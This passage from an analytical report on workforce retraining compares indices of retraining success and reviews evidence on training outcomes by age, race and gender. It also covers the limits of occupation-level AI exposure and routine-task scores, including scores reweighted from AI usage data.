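Index = 0.5 × 0.03 − 0.25 × (−0.4) − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.015

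The two routine changes cancel out, and the higher pay makes the move a narrow success. If truck driving scored 7 for routine manual work instead of 6, the index would be −0.01, and the move would count as a failure despite a 43 percent rise in earnings.

Hyman and colleagues' AI Retrainability Index multiplies the change in the AI exposure of a trainee's occupation by their gain in earnings, both compared with their match. The change in exposure is measured in standard deviations, and the earnings gain is rescaled to run from 0 for the worst result in the data to 1 for the best. Customer service is highly exposed on the 2018 score, while industrial truck drivers are among the least exposed workers in the data, as co-author Karen Ni told the Harvard Gazette (2025). Industrial truck drivers mostly operate forklifts, so their exposure may differ from that of other truck drivers, and the numbers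 in this example are invented. Suppose customer service is one standard deviation above average exposure and truck driving is one below. If a trainee moves from customer service to truck driving while their match returns to customer service, the trainee's relative change in exposure is −2. With a rescaled earnings gain of 0.6, the move scores −2 × 0.6 = −1.2.

| Measure | What counts as success | Customer service to truck driving |
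|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Canedy's index | Higher pay and less routine work, added together | 0.015, a narrow success |
| Hyman and colleagues' earnings comparison | Earning more than the match | A success if she out-earns her match |
| Hyman and colleagues' AI Retrainability Index | Higher pay in *more* AI-exposed work | −1.2, a failure |

Under the AI Retrainability Index, no pay rise could make this move count as a success. A larger rise would lower the score further. For example, a rescaled gain of 0.9 would give −1.8. Hyman and colleagues designed the index to find occupations whose workers benefit from moving towards AI, and it is reasonable for that purpose, but it gives a negative score to the moves that they now say produced most of the gains.

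This means their best-known estimate, that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable", can be too low. Many people in the other occupations may find better-paid work that is less exposed to AI, which would count as retraining in the ordinary sense of a new job at comparable or better pay. The estimate can also be too high. Legal occupations, where paralegals were the largest group, ranked at the top because people who left them tended to move into even more exposed work, which AI may threaten next.

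### The missing occupation codes

Both studies require data on people's occupations before and after the programme, but most of the records don't include them. Local boards can decide whether to report occupations, and many states don't collect occupations along with earnings.

Jacobs and Canedy could calculate their main index for only 229,966 periods of participation, about 1 percent of the total. Mississippi supplied roughly 83,000 of these, or 36 percent, although it accounts for 1.5 percent of all records. Texas has 2.9 million records but supplied fewer than 100 index scores.

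To compensate, they gave more weight to under-represented groups, based on age, sex, race, education, income and the help people received. The weights do not include the state, so a reweighted sample can still have far too many people from Mississippi, for example.

This is especially likely to affect the results by race. Black participants were twice as likely as White participants to have a score, and 63 percent of people in Mississippi had a positive outcome, compared with 47 percent in Massachusetts. Some of the six-point gap between Black and White participants could come from differences between states.

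Jacobs and Canedy also calculated the share with a positive outcome using the average routine scores of participants' industries, which were available for about 11 million records. On this measure, the share falls to 50 percent for Black participants, 49 percent for Hispanic participants and 47 percent for White participants. It is 48 percent for both men and women and 45 percent in the Dislocated Worker programme. Average earnings fell slightly among people who received no training, so the people with occupation codes seem to have done better than the rest.

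The industry version is a useful check on earnings but measures tasks poorly, because it gives a hospital's billing clerks and surgeons the same routine scores. Where Jacobs and Canedy had both kinds of data, changes in the industry scores explained only 1 to 3 percent of the variation in the occupation scores.

Hyman and colleagues had occupation codes for 22 percent of training periods. After they also required complete earnings and background information, they were left with 108,215 matched trainees out of 1.67 million, or about 6.5 percent. They found that people with and without codes had similar measured characteristics. Jacobs and Canedy suspect that the boards with the best records may also run the best programmes, a difference this comparison would miss. This is less of a problem for Hyman and colleagues' estimates, because a trainee's match usually comes from the same part of the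 country and benefits from the same local economy. It is still unclear whether the gains would be as large in places that don't report occupations.

### Who chooses training, and when

People who train may differ from people who only look for work in unrecorded ways, such as determination or having childcare. In the first version of their August 2025 paper, Hyman and colleagues wrote that people might choose training themselves or follow a caseworker's guidance. In the reissued version, they stress that caseworkers must evaluate applicants first, and they argue that this makes selection partly random. That reading is generous, because a caseworker with a limited budget has good reason to approve the applicants who seem most likely to finish the course and find a job.

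Trainees and their matches had similar earnings in each of the three quarters before the programme, even though the researchers had not matched them on earnings. This is the researchers' better evidence, because any hidden advantage would have to be one that had not yet affected pay.

Three quarters is a short history, however, and people often sign up for training just after their earnings drop, which economists call the Ashenfelter dip. Suppose a clerk normally earns $10,000 a quarter, her employer cuts her hours so that she earns $6,000, and after training she earns $9,000. A before-and-after comparison shows a gain of $3,000, although she still earns $1,000 less than she used to. If a similar clerk with the same dip got back to $8,500 without training, then training raised the first clerk's earnings by $500. Both clerks would count as successes on Jacobs and Canedy's index if their work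 was no more routine than before.

Matching corrects for the drop in earnings before training only if the trainee and the matched worker would have recovered at the same rate without training. A trainee whose hours were cut for one bad season and a matched worker whose occupation is disappearing could have identical earnings for three quarters but very different prospects.

When Jacobs and Canedy did their own matching, which included earlier earnings, the advantage of training disappeared. Before matching, 61 percent of trainees had a positive outcome, compared with 58 percent of other participants. After matching, trainees scored 0.009 lower on the index. The researchers treat this result cautiously because the two groups remained quite different and many trainees shared a match.

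Trainees could earn noticeably more and still score lower on the index, so the result does not necessarily contradict the gains that Hyman and colleagues found. With the range of earnings assumed in the truck-driving example, a 14 percent rise in pay raises the index by about 0.006. A rise of 0.05 in routine manual work, the difference between trainees and other participants before matching, lowers it by 0.0125.

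The choice of weights matters for the same reason. Jacobs and Canedy recalculated the index 500 times with random weights on pay and the two kinds of routine work. Their results imply that the ranking of trainees and non-trainees reversed in about 70 percent of the trials. Whether training "worked" on this index depends on how much weight pay gets relative to routine work, which is a value judgement.

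Registered apprentices did better, with 71 percent having a positive outcome. After matching, they scored 0.038 higher than similar participants. But only about 13,000 of the more than one million trainees were apprentices, and an apprentice needs an employer who has already agreed to hire them.

### What the randomised trials found

Random assignment removes the problem of who chooses training, because chance decides who gets the offer. In 2008, the Labor Department commissioned a randomized test of the Workforce Investment Act, WIOA's predecessor. According to Abt Associates' *How to Help More Americans Get Jobs and Earn More*, the test took place at representative sites around the country and measured the effects of intensive job-placement help and of skills training, with the first results after 15 months.

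The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank and a critic of the main federal job-training programmes, says trial results released in November 2016 showed that they were ineffective. The trial covered the Adult and Dislocated Worker programmes but not the one for young people. Jacobs and Canedy also report that past randomised trials found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. A single trial can fail to detect a small gain, so it helps to combine the results of many.

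Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* covers 56 randomised American studies. On average, being offered a place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person offered a place. Work Shift, a newsletter, reported slightly lower averages of two points and $800 when the review came out. A few programmes that train people with employers in a growing industry raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, but attempts to copy them have often failed.

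Hyman and colleagues' original estimate of $1,470 a quarter comes to nearly $5,900 a year, about six times the average gain in the trials. Part of the gap arises because the trials' average includes people who were offered a place but never took it up. If only half took it up and they received all the benefit, they would have gained $2,000 a year, still about a third of Hyman and colleagues' figure. WIOA's vouchers also cost about $2,500 each, a fraction of the cost of the programmes in the trials. If cheaper training was followed by much larger gains, an unusually strong labour market or the kind of people who signed up probably contributed.

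The trials didn't sort people by AI exposure, so they don't show whether workers from exposed jobs gain more or less than others. Hyman and colleagues did compare the two groups, and that comparison may be more reliable than their dollar amounts. If motivation inflates the gains of exposed and less exposed trainees by the same $1,000, the difference between the groups doesn't change. The difference would be biased if motivation inflated one group's gains more, for example because the few former office workers willing to learn to drive a truck were unusually determined.

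## Do age, race and gender change what retraining delivers?

Age makes the clearest difference to what workers gain from retraining, because older workers have fewer years to earn back the cost. Gender affects which courses people choose and which jobs they enter afterwards. There is less evidence on race, but it suggests that Black workers are less likely to get into training and can still face hiring barriers after earning a certificate.

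### The same course at 35 and at 60

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005), in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, treat a course as an investment that pays back a little each year. By their formula, it is worth taking if:

G × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^N) / r > C

G is the yearly rise in earnings, r the interest rate after inflation, N the number of working years left, and C the cost, including any pay lost while studying. The left side converts all the future gains into today's money.

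The table uses their example of a course that costs $10,000 and raises pay by $2,000 a year, with a 2 percent interest rate. Both people plan to retire at 65.

| | Aged 35 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Working years left | 30 | 5 |
| Value today of $1 a year until retirement | $22.40 | $4.71 |
| Value today of the higher pay | $44,800 | $9,400 |
| Cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Net result | +$34,800 | −$600 |

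The 60-year-old loses money even though she learns as much and gets the same raise. She would need a raise of about $9,500 a year to do as well as the 35-year-old, but much less would make the course worthwhile for her. If she works until 67, she comes out about $2,900 ahead, and a $2,500 training voucher would put her about $1,900 ahead even if she retires at 65.

Retraining often costs older workers more because they give up more pay to study. Jacobson and colleagues found that full-time study was associated with a 75 percent drop in earnings for displaced workers aged 35 or over and a 60 percent drop for younger ones. They call these figures upper limits, since some people enrolled only because they could not find work.

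The number of years a worker earns the raise also depends on how long the new skill stays useful. If machines take over the 35-year-old's new job after ten years and the raise ends, the net gain falls from $34,800 to about $8,000.

### Who enrols and who finishes

Jacobson and colleagues tested the payback argument on about 65,000 people in Washington State who lost jobs between 1990 and 1994. They matched earnings records to the files of the state's community colleges, which offer two-year degrees and short vocational courses.

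Older people were less likely to enrol, as the formula predicts. Among men with similar schooling, previous pay and previous industries, those aged 35 to 39 were 6 percentage points more likely to enrol than those aged 55 to 60, and those aged 20 to 24 were 23 points more likely. Among women, the differences were 8 and 26 points.

About four in five people who enrolled finished at least one course, and age made little difference to that share. But the oldest students took fewer courses. Among women who earned any credits, those aged 35 to 39 earned about 11 more than those aged 55 to 60, or roughly two extra courses. Among men, the difference was about eight credits. Few people of any age completed enough courses for a degree or certificate.

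Women were more likely than men to enrol (24 percent compared with 17 percent), and those who enrolled were about as likely as men to earn credits. Race seems to have affected access more. The published figures imply that roughly 12 percent of minority workers completed a course, compared with 17 percent of other workers. Differences in schooling could explain some of this gap, because people who trained already had more education. The study does not compare completion rates by race among those who enrolled.

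The design of a course can also affect who finishes. *Does Course Structure Increase STEM Employment for Women and Underrepresented Minorities* (2024) examined three coding courses run by LaunchCode, which combines classes with apprenticeships. People on its Women+ course were roughly twice as likely as the comparison group to complete both the class and the apprenticeship. If women drop out of other coding courses more often, the way those courses are taught may be part of the reason.

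### What training adds to pay

A year of community college raised earnings by about 7 percent for displaced men aged 35 or over and by about 10 percent for displaced women of that age. Jacobson and colleagues found similar gains for younger workers, so older students do not seem to have learned less.

The table shows how many people in each group completed at least one course and how much a year of courses returned per dollar of cost, in today's money. The return to society is lower because taxpayers covered about four-fifths of the colleges' costs.

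| Displaced workers | Completed a course | Return to the student per $1 | Return to society per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 35 | 17% | $3.88 | $2.04 |
| Men 35 and over | 11% | $2.27 | $1.34 |
| Women under 35 | 23% | $4.52 | $2.04 |
| Women 35 and over | 17% | $3.05 | $1.49 |

The older students were about 43 on average, so most were not nearing retirement, and the calculation assumes they will work another 22 years. If they had only five years of work left and the same yearly gain, the return to the student would drop to about $0.70 per dollar for men and $0.94 for women. Even these figures are probably too high, because earnings were lower than expected in the first few quarters after college and the gains grew only later.

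The older students may also have been unusual for their age. Someone with few working years left has reason to enrol only if she expects a large raise, so older people who train should gain more than younger ones. Jacobson and colleagues were surprised to find equal gains. This may be because a typical older worker would gain less from training than a typical younger one. If so, persuading more older people to enrol would bring smaller benefits. The sample also includes only people who kept working in the state for years afterwards, so it leaves out anyone who trained, found no work and retired.

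The return on retraining also depends heavily on how much pay students gave up. *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2003), an earlier version of the research, estimates that society's yearly return on training older workers was about 11 percent if they lost no pay by studying. If studying caused the whole drop in their earnings, the return could be below 2 percent for men and as low as 4 percent for women.

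Retraining can raise workers' pay substantially and still leave them earning far less than they used to. Four years after losing their jobs, Washington workers who had spent at least six years with their employer earned about 30 percent less than before, while those with less than three years earned about 10 percent less. Returning to the old pay after a 30 percent loss takes a 43 percent raise, several times what a year of college added. Older workers have usually been with their employers longer, so they are less likely to meet the standard of comparable or better pay, even if training helps them as much as it helps younger workers.

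The evidence on whether returns to retraining differ by race is old. Jacobson and colleagues summarise a study by the economist Orley Ashenfelter of people who took federally funded vocational classes in 1964. In the second year after training, the classes raised annual earnings, in 2002 dollars, by about $830 for white men, $2,065 for minority men, $2,020 for white women and $2,870 for minority women. The men's gains shrank in later years, while the women's lasted at least five years.

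A group can gain more than others from training and still face discrimination. If training raises a White worker's pay from $600 to $650 a week and a Black worker's from $450 to $550, the Black worker gains twice as much and still earns $100 less. For the same reason, the slightly higher success rate of Black participants in WIOA does not show that employers treated them equally.

### Different courses and different jobs for women and men

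Women's percentage gains from training are usually larger than men's, partly because women earn less to begin with. In Washington, across all ages, a year of college raised women's pay by 13 percent and men's by 9 percent. In dollars, older women came out about $11,600 ahead over their remaining careers and older men about $9,800, but younger men did slightly better than younger women.

Women could have gained more from a different mix of courses. A year of the more quantitative courses raised women's earnings by 29 percent and men's by 14 percent, but Jacobson and colleagues found little evidence that the other courses raised earnings. Women completed nearly two-thirds of their credits in the less quantitative courses, compared with about half for men.

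Comparing women's and men's gains from job programmes can mislead if the two groups receive different help. In a randomised trial in Texas in 1984 and 1985, being offered a place in a job programme raised women's earnings by nearly 34 percent and men's by about 8 percent. But the men were mostly in Houston, which offered classes, and the women mostly in El Paso, which offered subsidised training with employers. Half the women and more than half the men got only help looking for work.

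The most common destinations for WIOA trainees are also divided by gender, with mostly men in truck driving and mostly women in nursing. Median yearly pay in May 2024 was about $94,000 for registered nurses, $62,000 for practical nurses and $57,000 for drivers of heavy trucks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The median for home health and personal care aides, who are also mostly women, was about $35,000.

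"Care work" therefore includes both the best and the worst paid of these jobs, and the better-paid ones mostly require longer courses. A registered nurse needs at least two years of college, while an aide or a truck driver can start after a few weeks of training. A woman who starts training as a nurse at 60 would have perhaps three years left to earn back two years of study, whereas a man who gets a truck licence at that age starts earning almost at once. Few well-paid women's jobs have short courses, which probably makes retraining late in life harder for women than for men, although the studies of federal training do not report results by age and gender together.

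Coding courses once offered another way into well-paid work. People who won a place in the LaunchCode programme were more likely to work in science and technology and earned more, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of STEM Education and Apprenticeships on Economic Mobility* (2025). Most of the gain seems to have come from the apprenticeships rather than the classes.

AI has since reduced the demand for beginners. WDRB, a local news station, reported that Code Louisville, a coding programme in Kentucky, is closing after 13 years because AI is taking the jobs it trained people for. The programme's director said it was no longer helping enough people find work. The advice to choose quantitative courses was based on the job market of the 1990s, so it may not hold for every technical subject now.

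### Who finds work again

Retraining helps workers only if someone hires them afterward. Some groups of people who lose a job they have held for at least three years are much more likely than others to be working again when the government surveys them. The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2014) figures with those from the newest survey, in January 2026.

| Share working again | January 2014 | January 2026 |
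|---|---|---|
| All displaced workers | 61.3% | 66.1% |
| Aged 25–54 | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| Aged 55–64 | 53.2% | 57.3% |
| Men | 64.1% | 68.0% |
| Women | 57.7% | 64.0% |
| White | 62.2% | 66.9% |
| Black | 54.6% | 60.9% |
| Asian | 58.7% | 85.3% |

The rate for Hispanic workers in 2026 was 64.2 percent. The rate for Asian workers rose by 21.8 points in the two years to January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An increase this large may partly reflect the small number of Asian workers in the survey.

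The age gap in employment was about 15 percentage points in both years, but much of it comes from people who stopped looking for work. In 2014, workers aged 55 to 64 were 11 points more likely than younger workers to have left the labour force and 4 points more likely to be unemployed. Some of those who left wanted to retire, and others had given up on finding a job.

In 2014, Black displaced workers were less likely than White ones to have left the labour force but more likely to be unemployed (30.6 percent compared with 20.1 percent). In January 2026, displaced women were also more likely than men to be unemployed (21.7 percent compared with 15.1 percent), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). These figures cover workers from every kind of job, whether or not they trained, so they cannot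 show whether outcomes differ by race or gender among people with the same background.

For many displaced workers, finding a new job is a bigger problem than its pay. Farber (2017), in *Employment, Hours, and Earnings Consequences of Job Loss*, used the same series of surveys to study job losses from 1981 to 2015. People who went from one full-time job to another lost relatively little weekly pay on average, and a substantial minority earned more than before. These results look more hopeful than the Washington ones, probably because Farber's average covers only people who found full-time work and includes many who had not been in their old jobs for long.

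### Skill gaps and hiring barriers

Older people could have trouble finding work because their skills are out of date or because employers prefer younger applicants. Researchers can separate the two explanations with field experiments in which they send employers applications from invented people. David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button sent more than 40,000 such applications. In a 2019 paper, they found strong evidence of discrimination against older women, especially near retirement age, and considerably less evidence of discrimination against older men.

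Retraining does little about barriers that come from employers' preferences, because it changes only what workers can do. A Congressional Research Service review (2008) of federal help for older displaced workers found only one programme that tried to increase employers' demand for them.

Hurst and colleagues tried to separate skill gaps from discrimination to explain why the gap between Black and White men had closed for contact tasks, such as dealing with customers, but not for abstract tasks. In their model, a person's occupation depends on their skills, on discrimination that varies by task, and on how much employers pay for each task.

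Hurst and colleagues used outside evidence to separate the effects of skills and discrimination. They measured skills with test scores from two generations of young Americans. Among people with the same education, the average gap between Black and White scores fell from 1.0 standard deviations in the generation first surveyed in 1979 to 0.6 in the one first surveyed in 1997. To study discrimination, they compared regions using surveys of White people's attitudes. They concluded that changes in the racial gap in work involving contact with other people are a good guide to changes in prejudice.

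By these measures, skill gaps and prejudice both declined, yet the wage gap between Black and White men has barely narrowed since 1980. Hurst and colleagues attribute this to the rising pay for abstract work. For example, if Black workers averaged 0.4 standard deviations less of an abstract skill and employers paid 10 percent more for each standard deviation, the skill gap would lower Black workers' pay by 4 percent. If the skill gap then halved while the pay for each standard deviation doubled, the loss would still be 4 percent (0.2 × 20).

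If this is right, training in abstract skills could do more for Black workers' pay now than in 1980. But test scores partly reflect unequal schooling, so some of what the method counts as a skill gap results from earlier discrimination. The contact gap is also an indirect measure, so although it has nearly disappeared, employers may still treat applicants unequally for some kinds of work.

A more direct test suggests they do not. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. They randomly varied the applicants' names (such as Darius Jackson and Colin Schneider), internships and computer skills, and recorded which applicants employers contacted.

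Employers contacted about 16 percent of White male applicants, and the rate for Black men was 2.1 percentage points lower. The gap was 1.7 points in office jobs and 5.1 points in management. Braun and colleagues describe the management gap as a 43 percent reduction, but they divide the gap by the contact rate for all applicants to management jobs. Dividing by White men's rate, which must be higher, would give a reduction of about a third.

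To explain the pattern, Braun and colleagues used Acemoglu and Autor's task scores to estimate how much hiring for each job depends on personal judgement:

Discretion = B / (B + P)

B rises with a job's analytical and interpersonal scores, and P rises with its routine cognitive score. The idea is that employers can check whether a bookkeeper knows the software but have to guess from a résumé whether someone will lead a team well.

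In low-discretion jobs, an internship in sales or client work, or skills in programming and data analysis, narrowed the gap for minority applicants by about 4 points, effectively closing it. The same credentials did not narrow the gap in high-discretion jobs. Because Braun and colleagues assigned the credentials at random, this is good evidence that qualifications can overcome a hiring barrier in some jobs but not in others.

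The reason for the difference is less certain because the researchers did not observe how employers made their decisions. High-discretion jobs also differ from other jobs in pay and in the kinds of firm that offer them. An earlier experiment with 108 large employers, which Braun and colleagues cite, found no link between racial gaps and how analytical or routine a job was. The applicants were all new graduates, so the results may not apply to a 50-year-old with a new certificate and a long career in another field.

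If these findings do apply, they are discouraging for Black workers displaced from clerical jobs. A credential closed the gap mostly in routine office jobs, which AI can increasingly do. In management, where Black applicants were furthest behind equally qualified White men, a new qualification would leave the gap unchanged.

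## How much can an occupation's score say about the person who holds the job?

An occupation's score describes the average job in that occupation fairly well but is a poor guide to what any one worker does. Because everyone in an occupation gets the same score, differences in scores between groups come entirely from which occupations people hold. In surveys of workers' own tasks, roughly half of the variation is between people in the same occupation.

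### Equal scores, different work

Suppose clerks spend an average of 24 hours a week on routine tasks and managers spend 8. An occupation score assigns 24 hours to every clerk and 8 to every manager. The table shows two invented cases, each with two groups of equal size.

| Case | Share who are clerks (A, B) | Clerks' routine hours (A, B) | Managers' routine hours (A, B) | Gap by occupation score | True gap |
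|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gap | 50%, 50% | 28, 20 | 10, 6 | 0 hours | 6 hours |
| Exaggerated gap | 75%, 25% | 23, 27 | 5, 9 | 8 hours | 5 hours |

In the first case, the groups hold the same jobs, so both get an average of 16 hours. But people in Group A do more of the routine work within each job, perhaps because supervisors hand them the filing. Their true average is 19 hours, compared with 13 for Group B.

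In the second case, Group A has more clerks, so the scores give it 20 hours and Group B 12. Within each job, though, Group A does less routine work than Group B, and the true averages are 18.5 and 13.5. In general:

True gap = Σ (a − b) × x + Σ (a × d_A − b × d_B)

a and b are the shares of each group in an occupation, x is the occupation's average, and d_A and d_B are how far each group's members in that occupation differ from x. Occupation scores supply only the first sum. Cole and colleagues' results by age, race and gender, which they publish as ranks, leave out the second.

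### What workers report about their own tasks

To measure what an occupation's score misses, researchers have to ask individual workers about their jobs. In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2013) analysed answers from 1,333 Americans in 241 occupations. Their abstract scale covers reading long documents, using mathematics, solving problems that take at least half an hour, and managing others. Their routine scale combines time spent on short, repetitive tasks with a lack of face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or students. They measured physical work with a single question.

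| Type of task | Variation within occupations | Same, corrected for small samples | Correlation of workers' answers with O*NET score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 47% | 57% | 0.47 |
| Routine | 52% | 64% | 0.33 |
| Physical | 38% | 46% | 0.50 |

The survey has only five or six workers per occupation, so an occupation's average matches their answers partly by chance. Without the correction, occupation would seem to explain more of the differences between workers than it does. There is probably also an error in the other direction, because two people who do identical work may describe it differently.

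Wages help to show that the task differences within an occupation are more than noise. Among people in the same occupation, those who scored one standard deviation higher on abstract work earned about 7 percent more, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on physical work earned about 14 percent less. The wage difference for routine work was small and could be due to chance, so the evidence that people in the same occupation do different tasks is weakest there.

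The last column compares workers' own answers with the O*NET scores that Acemoglu and Autor built. A correlation of 0.33 means that O*NET's routine score accounts for about 11 percent of the differences between individual workers' answers (0.33 × 0.33). Different definitions explain part of the mismatch, because O*NET's routine items cover accuracy and the pace of equipment but not contact with customers.

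### Differences between people in the same occupation

Women did more routine work than men even in the same occupation. Among Americans with similar education and experience, Autor and Handel found a gap of 0.27 standard deviations, which fell to 0.15 when they compared people in the same occupation. Occupation scores would therefore miss more than half of the gap. Autor and Handel attribute the whole gap to occupations in their conclusion, but that is inconsistent with their own estimates. If the result holds more widely, census comparisons based on occupation scores understate how much more routine work women do than men.

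In abstract work, by contrast, women scored 0.31 standard deviations below similar men overall but only 0.04 below men in the same occupation, so occupation scores would capture nearly all of that gap.

The survey found no clear differences between Black and White workers in the same occupation. But it included only about 130 Black workers, and its data can't rule out a gap in routine work of nearly 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. It had only 12 Asian respondents, too few for a useful comparison with other workers.

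An occupation's score doesn't capture the large differences among Hispanic workers within that occupation. Those who answered the survey in English did 0.35 standard deviations more abstract work than similar White workers in the same occupation, while those who answered in Spanish did about 0.26 less.

Autor and Handel measured years of potential work experience instead of age. Within an occupation, people with more experience did more abstract and less routine work, but the pattern began to reverse after roughly 20 years. This may help explain why employment has fallen among young workers in AI-exposed jobs but not among their older colleagues. If beginners do the more routine part of a job, AI could take over much of their work but little of their experienced colleagues' work. Nobody has yet tested this with data on the tasks individual workers have done since 2022.

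Agasisti, Johnes and Paccagnella (2020), in *Tasks, Occupations and Wages in OECD Countries*, repeated the exercise with about 64,000 workers in 21 mostly rich countries, surveyed in 2011 and 2012. Occupation, personal characteristics and country together explained 35 percent of the variation in abstract work and 38 percent in physical work. These shares were lower than in the American survey, partly because the researchers used 113 broad occupations instead of 241 narrower ones.

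Occupation scores captured almost all of the gender gap in abstract work in the American results, but almost none of it in this survey. Women did 0.34 standard deviations less abstract work than similar men, and the gap was still 0.33 within occupations. This survey used broader occupations, which leave more room for men and women to hold different jobs under one heading, and its questions put more emphasis on persuading and negotiating.

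Age made no clear difference once Agasisti and colleagues accounted for how long people had been in their current job. They do not report results by race. Their results on routine work are hard to use, because four of the five questions are about how freely workers can choose their hours, speed, methods and order of tasks. Professionals score as doing more routine work than machine operators on the resulting index, which suggests that it measures something other than routine work.

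Neither survey can be used to check the results for a group as narrow as Black women aged 58. The American sample probably included only about 60 Black women of all ages.

### How 38 percent of jobs at high risk became 9 percent

A prominent forecast by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over whole occupations. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) accounted for the range of tasks within each occupation, which lowered the estimated share of American jobs at risk from 38 to 9 percent. These are jobs with an estimated automation potential above 70 percent, according to Das Progressive Zentrum's *No need for automation angst but automation policies*. The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) also gives an average of 9 percent across OECD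 countries, from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

The cut-off makes the total sensitive to differences between workers in the same occupation. Suppose 100 bookkeepers have an average risk of 75 percent. An occupation-based estimate counts all 100 as high-risk. But if 40 of them mostly enter data and have a risk of 90 percent, while the other 60 also advise clients and have a risk of 65 percent, only the 40 are above the cut-off.

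Worker-level data can also raise the total, since an occupation that averages 60 percent may include some people above 70. In practice the total fell sharply. Das Progressive Zentrum suggests that many jobs include tasks that are hard to automate and that workers specialise in different ones.

Both estimates, 9 percent and 38 percent, rest on judgements about machines from before modern language models, so neither is a forecast of what AI will do. But comparing them still shows that the number of people "at high risk" can change fourfold without any change in the technology.

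### When the job changes before the score does

O*NET takes about ten years to update every occupation. Autor and Handel add that the delay differs between occupations, which makes it hard to follow changes within jobs. Suppose software takes over the same amount of routine work from secretaries and bookkeepers in the same year. If O*NET surveys secretaries the next year and bookkeepers eight years later, a group with many secretaries will seem to have moved away from routine work much sooner than a group with many bookkeepers.

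Changes within occupations were at least as important as shifts in employment between them in explaining the decline of routine work from 1960 to 2000, according to *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017). The paper counted task-related words in 4.2 million newspaper job advertisements from those years. Words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 1.01 to 0.57 per thousand, while words for interpersonal tasks rose from 3.36 to 5.83.

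*The changing nature of work in the US* (World Economic Forum, 2020) goes further than the same researchers' published article and states that most of the change in workers' tasks happened within occupations. Managers, for example, came to do more analytical and interpersonal work and less routine work.

Using old scores can lead a study to underestimate how much changes in tasks contributed to inequality. Between 1960 and 2000, the earnings gap between American men at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew by 42 log points. Atalay and colleagues attributed 23 of those points to changes in the mix of tasks when they let each occupation's tasks change over time, but only 4 when they held each occupation's tasks fixed.

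Job advertisements are imperfect evidence because they describe what employers want from new staff, not what existing staff do. These advertisements came from newspapers in New York and Boston, although the researchers found that their mix of occupations was similar to the census. Freeman and colleagues found that most of the change in job attributes from 2005 to 2015 also happened within occupations. How automated or repetitive an occupation was at the start was only weakly related to whether its employment later grew or shrank.

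### Scores built from AI conversations

Records of what people ask AI systems to do are much more current than O*NET's surveys, but they describe the people who use a particular product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares these users with the American workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of employment but 32 percent of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52 percent of its business use. Food preparation workers account for 8.8 percent of employment but 0.7 percent of consumer conversations.

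Yin and Ogut adjust for this by dividing an occupation's score by its over-representation among users:

Reweighted score = original score ÷ (share of conversations ÷ share of employment)

For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, the ratio is 32.3 / 3.4, so the adjustment divides their score by about 9.5. For food preparation, it multiplies the score by about 12.6.

They applied the method to the observed-exposure measure that Anthropic published in March 2026. Before reweighting, the most exposed occupations included technical specialists such as statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Afterwards, the most exposed were people in ordinary office, sales and service jobs, such as customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

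This new ranking also needs caution, because the formula multiplies each score by the occupation's share of employment, and the top three occupations are all very large. Multiplying makes sense if the original score rises in proportion to the number of conversations, but otherwise it can raise an occupation's rank just because the occupation is large. Having millions of other cashiers doesn't make one cashier's job more exposed. Yin and Ogut also report that customer service representatives rose 145 places, but that occupation was already second on Anthropic's published list, so they must have started from a different ranking.

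The choice of ranking could still affect who gets help. Under the unadjusted ranking, $3.87 billion of a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund would go to occupations with above-median pay where more than 60 percent of workers had degrees. The reweighted ranking would move that money to middle-wage occupations.

Yin and Ogut then used the American Community Survey from 2015 to 2024 to test whether employment had changed more in exposed occupations since 2022. The table shows the change in the employment rate, in percentage points, linked to a score one standard deviation higher. A value of −0.5 means five fewer people employed per thousand. A dagger marks estimates that are unlikely to be due to chance.

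| Group | Anthropic's observed exposure | Observed exposure, reweighted | Claude, consumer use | Claude, business use | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.07 | +0.01 | −0.13† | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Men | −0.39† | −0.04 | −0.31† | −0.24† | −0.45† |
| White | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.18† | −0.16† | −0.07 |
| Black | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.54† | −0.24 | −0.40† |
| Hispanic | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.23† | −0.17† | −0.09 |
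| Under 35 | −0.15† | +0.04 | −0.29† | −0.19† | −0.36† |
| 50 and over | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.15† | −0.04 | 0.00 |

By consumer use of Claude, Black workers' employment fell three times as much as White workers'. By Anthropic's observed exposure, the two estimates are almost the same and neither is clearly different from zero. A researcher with only one of these scores could report either a large racial gap or none. Men's losses are more consistent, but they too nearly disappear after reweighting. (Yin and Ogut's description of the results for women does not match their table, so the figures here follow the table.)

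The columns differ partly because of who uses each product and partly because the scores cover different sets of occupations, so the number of survey records ranges from 8.6 million to 12.3 million. For most of the scores, employment in exposed occupations was already on a different path before 2022. When the researchers left out the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021, the overall estimate for Anthropic's measure shrank from −0.14 to almost zero. The table is therefore stronger evidence that these estimates are unstable than that AI has hurt particular groups.

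### What occupation scores are good for

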